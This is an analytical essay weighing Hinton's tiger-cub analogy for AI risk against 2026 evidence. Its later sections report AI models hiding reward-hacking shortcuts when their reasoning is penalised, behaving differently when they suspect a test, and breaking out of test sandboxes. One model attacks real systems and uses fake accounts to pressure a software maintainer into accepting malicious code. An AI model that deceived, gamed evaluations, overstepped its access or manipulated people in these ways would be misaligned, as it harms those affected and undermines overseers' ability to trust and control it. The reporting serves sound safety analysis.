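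By autumn he was also talking about aliens. "Now we're creating alien beings," he told the Guardian in October, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, and he gave people only a couple of years to adapt. He used the phrase again in November with Channel 4 News, where Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, quotes him on the need to work out how to "share the planet" with a superintelligence. It wasn't a replacement for the tiger. The Geneva session of July 2025, in which he used the cub, had the title *Are we creating alien beings?*

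Hinton uses the alien comparison to make a different point, about what AI is. In the abstract for his MIT talk *Living with Alien Beings*, he promised to discuss why the public isn't more scared, and attacked the idea that large language models are "just stochastic parrots", programs that string words together without understanding them. People who think of AI as a parrot won't worry about what it may want when it grows up. An alien also fits Hinton's uncertainty better than a tiger does, much as a cub of unknown species would. But an alien lacks a cub's charm, so the comparison no longer warns people that charm can fool them.

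The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the word "beings". Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that researchers are making "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings, which is not the same as making real beings. Marcus may well be right about consciousness, though Hinton told Kantrowitz he believes AI is already conscious. His objection matters less to the tiger cub analogy, because blackmail harms its victim whether or not the blackmailer is only a fictional character.

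### Huang's zero

On 19 September, Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’* (2026) gave in its headline the view of Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, on the "extinction-level" threat from AI. The same month, on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast, Huang said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong," according to Constantin, and called the estimate of 10% to 20% "not grounded on science".

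Hinton has made bad predictions. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. But he also backed neural networks for decades while most of his field thought them a dead end, so it is wrong to say that all his predictions were bad. Huang has a better point about the number, which Hinton had called a wild guess. But zero is a much bolder estimate, and it doesn't follow from the fact that nobody knows the right number.

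Hinton told the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. If you heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". Most people wouldn't, though a patient with a fatal disease might accept an operation with the same odds. Whether a 10% risk is too high depends on what people stand to gain and whether they could get it more safely by waiting. The bus comparison also omits the tiger analogy's point that the danger grows while the owner delays acting.

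He was less polite in September, when, in NDTV's paraphrase, he essentially called Huang a profiteer. Nvidia made enormous amounts of money selling AI chips, which is a good reason to check Huang's claims carefully but doesn't make them false.

Huang also told Klein that AI labs should not release systems they do not control. This is close to Hinton's condition that the owner must be very sure of the cub, but the two men disagree about whether anyone can be sure yet.

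Huang disputed a forecast, Marcus objected to a word, and Li and Boran criticized the mother and baby comparison, but none of them addressed the tiger cub analogy itself. Few experts seem to have discussed it in any detail, perhaps because Hinton's sentence is hard to reject as it stands. Hardly anyone would tell the owner of a tiger cub not to worry. A critic has to argue that AI isn't like a tiger cub, which turns the discussion to AI itself.

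### Does the wording change minds?

Hinton said that the tiger was the best way to understand the risk emotionally, which raises the question of whether such language affects people. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a related kind of language, which describes AI as if it were human. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed 815 responses, after excluding people who did badly on a reading test.

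Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. The questions covered loss of human control, responsibility for harm, jobs, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. Four groups read neutral explanations of either large language models or recommendation systems, written in either humanlike or plainer terms. For example, the humanlike version described models that "behave in ways" mathematicians did not expect, while the plainer one described models that "exhibit patterns". A fifth group, of 97 people, read warnings about catastrophic risks.

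The humanlike wording, a few changed verbs in a neutral article, made little or no difference to people's views. A single reading of the warnings changed those views substantially and also led readers to describe AI in more humanlike terms. The researchers leave open whether humanlike wording has an effect when people see it day after day.

The experiment doesn't show that the tiger analogy has no effect. It included no animals, and a cub that may kill you is a threat as well as a figure of speech. In that respect Hinton's analogy is closer to the fifth group's articles, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. But those articles differed from the neutral ones in both claims and wording, and no group read the same warnings in drier language, so the effect of the wording can't be isolated. The experiment also measured opinions, whereas Hinton was trying to make people feel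 a risk that they might already accept.

Researchers could easily test the analogy's effect directly by giving two groups Hinton's argument and his 10% to 20% estimate, with the tiger in only one version, and asking both how worried they were and how likely they thought a takeover was. The tiger would be having the effect Hinton wanted if it made people more worried without changing their estimates, but it would be misleading them if it left them thinking that disaster was nearly certain.

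## How far AI resembles a growing tiger: the evidence up to December 2026

Hinton's analogy is a fair warning only if AI resembles a tiger in the ways that matter. One obvious difference is that tigers inherit their hunting behaviour, whereas a model gets its disposition from training by a company that is trying to make it helpful. A critic could reasonably say that developers are raising something more like a dog. Whether the critic is right depends on whether training a model is more like taming an animal or breeding one.

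### A tame tiger and some friendly foxes

Antoine Yates got a tiger cub called Ming at about eight weeks old and raised it by hand in a Harlem apartment. Ming grew to more than 400 pounds. In October 2003, the tiger went for a kitten that Yates had taken in, and bit Yates badly when he stepped between them. One case can't show how often hand-raised tigers attack, but this one shows that getting a tiger used to a person doesn't necessarily change how it responds to small animals.

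Breeding, unlike training, can change the temperament that animals inherit. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness. Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start and later ran it, described the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The team began with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. An experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old. Only the tamest foxes could breed, typically no more than 5% of the males and 20% of the females. The team did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any tameness would come from inheritance.

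By the sixth generation the researchers had to add a new top class to their scale, for pups that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. The share of pups in this class rose from 18% in the tenth generation to 35% in the twentieth, and to between 70% and 80% by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations. Belyaev did not start with wild animals, because the foxes' ancestors had already spent decades on fur farms. Still, selection on behaviour alone also lowered the foxes' stress hormones, which fell within 12 generations to a little over half the level in ordinary farm foxes.

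Training a large language model is more like breeding foxes for tameness, as Belyaev did, than raising a tiger cub, as Yates did. Developers score a model's behaviour and adjust the weights that produce it, making high-scoring behaviour more likely. They can do this many times a day, while a fox breeder waits a year for each generation. This is probably the best reason to doubt that advanced AI will turn out like a grown tiger.

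The human writing that models learn from first is a kind of inheritance. Hinton had already compared training to bringing up a child. In an October 2026 interview, summarised by Huxiu, he added that telling a child to be honest doesn't undo the effects of growing up among liars. He would rather models encountered good behaviour first and bad behaviour later.

The fox comparison is limited because developers, like Belyaev, can select only on what they can observe. This worked well with foxes because a month-old pup doesn't know what the experimenter is looking for, so a pup that seems calm almost certainly is. In the same interview, Hinton worries that a clever enough model might learn to pass its evaluations rather than to behave well.

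Google accidentally came across a small example of a model becoming less likely to mention its shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

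These figures are worse together than separately. Suppose the run began with 100 shortcuts, 11 of them silent and 89 mentioned. If the 26% rise in the signs reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, the run ended with 126, about 46 of them silent and 80 mentioned. Anyone counting only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a fall of about a tenth and thought the penalty was helping, even though the total had risen by about a quarter.

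Training penalised mentions of shortcuts and so removed them, much as Belyaev's breeding removed biting. This could happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant. The penalised run was small, and none of Google's public models came from it, but it shows how selecting on visible behaviour can make a model look tamer without making it tamer.

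### Newer models that behave better

A tiger becomes more dangerous as it grows, whatever its mood, but stronger AI models have not always been harder to trust than the ones before them. In November 2026 Help Net Security reported, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, that Anthropic's new model overstepped the limits of its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The new model was also better at hacking.

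The model did improve on the tests, but it may have known that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment test. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested.

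A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the results only to the extent that it changes the model's behavior. A driver who notices a speed camera may already have been keeping to the limit. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and a model that did so could recognize every test without affecting the results.

There is some evidence that models act differently when they think they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, which are based on a model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of the direction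 or size of the effect. A model might be more careful in a test, or less careful because it thinks nothing there is real.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise they are being evaluated. Both explanations could be true. The difference matters because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would produce a clean record whether or not it was safe. That record would be no better evidence of safety than the gentleness of a tiger cub still too small to do harm.

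Tests can still catch bad behaviour, as they did in September. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This counts against the idea that models have become too clever for testing to find anything. It also shows that the trend from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 isn't universal, since another company's newer model behaved worse.

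So Hinton's analogy is too pessimistic if it suggests that AI must become dangerous as it grows, but it is still right that people can infer little from an AI's good behaviour so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges, among other limitations of its assessment, that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believes.

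### A cub that grows only when somebody decides it should

Unlike a tiger cub, which grows up unless its owner starves it, a finished AI model doesn't grow by itself. It becomes stronger when people give it better tools or train it further, and a company needs a great deal of money, chips and electricity to build a much stronger successor. In AI, the growth that Hinton warns about therefore depends on a long series of human decisions. People could decide otherwise, which makes AI safer than a tiger, at least in principle.

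Hinton seems inconsistent about whether the development of more powerful AI can be stopped. In Shanghai in July 2025, he said that people have no way to eliminate AI. That October, he signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Yet he called more powerful AI inevitable in a later talk in Toronto, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our*.

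These positions conflict less than they seem to. A ban on superintelligence would leave today's AI in place, and one can support a ban while expecting it to fail. In the October 2026 interview, Huxiu reports, Hinton said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel and not only like its brakes. But a ban on superintelligence is a brake, even if it is needed only at one point in AI's development. Hinton's repeated claim that this development can't be stopped probably makes it a little less likely that anyone will try to stop it.

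Hinton's latest request fits better with his pessimism. On 13 October 2026, according to Constantin, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists signed an open letter that called for an international body. Its job would be to write rules for containing AI models capable of hacking, and to keep a record of cases in which containment failed. The signatories took it for granted that such models exist. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," Hinton told the Guardian that week.

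The main weakness in the hopeful view is the one Hinton raised in Shanghai, that if one country gives up AI, others won't. The tiger cub in the analogy has a single owner, who can decide alone to give it up. OpenAI's decision in September shows that a company can hold back a model it doesn't trust, but OpenAI kept building models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

AI's growth might also slow without anyone choosing to slow it. According to BetaKit, Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute, argues that computing infrastructure may run into physical limits before it can support superintelligence. Every tiger has a maximum size, and perhaps AI does too, but nobody knows what it is. A model also doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause trouble, and several caused trouble in 2026.

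### Teeth and open doors

A tiger's weapons are part of its body, whereas what an AI system can do depends partly on what people have connected it to. A system that is brilliant at hacking but has no network connection can mostly just produce text. B. Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at IIT Madras, makes this point in *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*, an interview with Warrier (2026). He says that people have to make "a long set of decisions" before anything happens in the real world, and that there is no "clean path from AI development to human extermination".

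Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a related argument about society as a whole. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital or a bank, for example, has to rearrange its work before an AI system can run much of it. If they are right, people will have some time to notice problems after a model becomes able to do something dangerous and before it is in a position to do it.

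The incidents of 2026 support the point about access. In July AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. It could not have reached any of them without the internet connection, which AISI could restrict afterwards, whereas a tiger's teeth are part of its body. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of the tests.

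People can also give an AI access to the outside world by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set the system up wrongly and it was online. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious, which is some reassurance that such cases are rare. But the first search had missed the fourth case, which happened in January, and the company found it only in August.

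Commercial pressure also favours giving AI agents more access, because an agent that can't use email or spend money is not much of an assistant. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the potential harm rises with the access an agent has. If thousands of people each make the sensible choice to connect an agent to one more account, the result can be much the same as if someone had decided to put AI in charge. Ravindran seems alert to this. *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity* (Warrier, 2026), the second part of the interview, quotes the professor's biggest fear, that people will rush to deploy AI before it is ready.

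A capable model can also pressure the people who make the decisions. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst of the July runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. The incident supports Ravindran's view because the model still depended on a human decision, but it also supports Hinton's because the model treated that decision as another obstacle to overcome. Limited access makes AI safer than a tiger only as long as the system can't gain more access through persuasion or hacking, and that protection weakens as models improve.

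### What the tiger leaves out

The July incident suggests that Hinton's test for a safe tiger cub, whether it will want to kill, is the wrong one for AI. Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise, and there is no sign that it was hostile to the maintainer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation to find out what had gone wrong. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation.

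This might have been an honest mistake, except that the model also frequently attacked in situations where its answer, when the researchers asked directly, was that real people would be harmed. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Ming didn't hate Yates either, but a tiger's lack of malice makes little practical difference because people keep away from tigers anyway. With AI, people may relax because they find no malice, and in this respect AI is more dangerous than the tiger image suggests.

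The same study shows that researchers can test an AI model in ways that a keeper cannot test a tiger. Järviniemi and colleagues could rerun the incident, vary the details and question the model about what it was doing. A keeper who could freeze and copy a tiger, then watch the copy in many different settings, would know far more about tigers than anyone does now. Developers can also look at a model's internal activity and go back to an older version if a new one turns out badly. Hinton pointed out in October that a stored model is a file that does nothing until somebody runs it.

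Copying also has drawbacks, because copies share flaws as well as knowledge. Someone will eventually find an escaped tiger, since it is a single animal, but the owner of a stolen AI file can't usefully recover it because the thieves can copy it again.

An AI system might behave better during inspections, whereas a tiger can't outwit its keeper in this way. As a result, AI was becoming harder to monitor in 2026 even as the need for monitoring grew. AISI found that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were declining. Developers can still study a model closely, but this advantage may not last, so it is most useful if they use it now.

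Finally, the tiger analogy leaves out misuse. An AI system can do great harm by obeying the wrong person, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) assesses misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation separately from loss of control. Reducing one danger can increase the other, because a model that always obeys may be easier for its owner to control but is also more useful to a criminal who steals it. Safety would therefore require being very sure of everyone who might control the system, as well as of the system itself.
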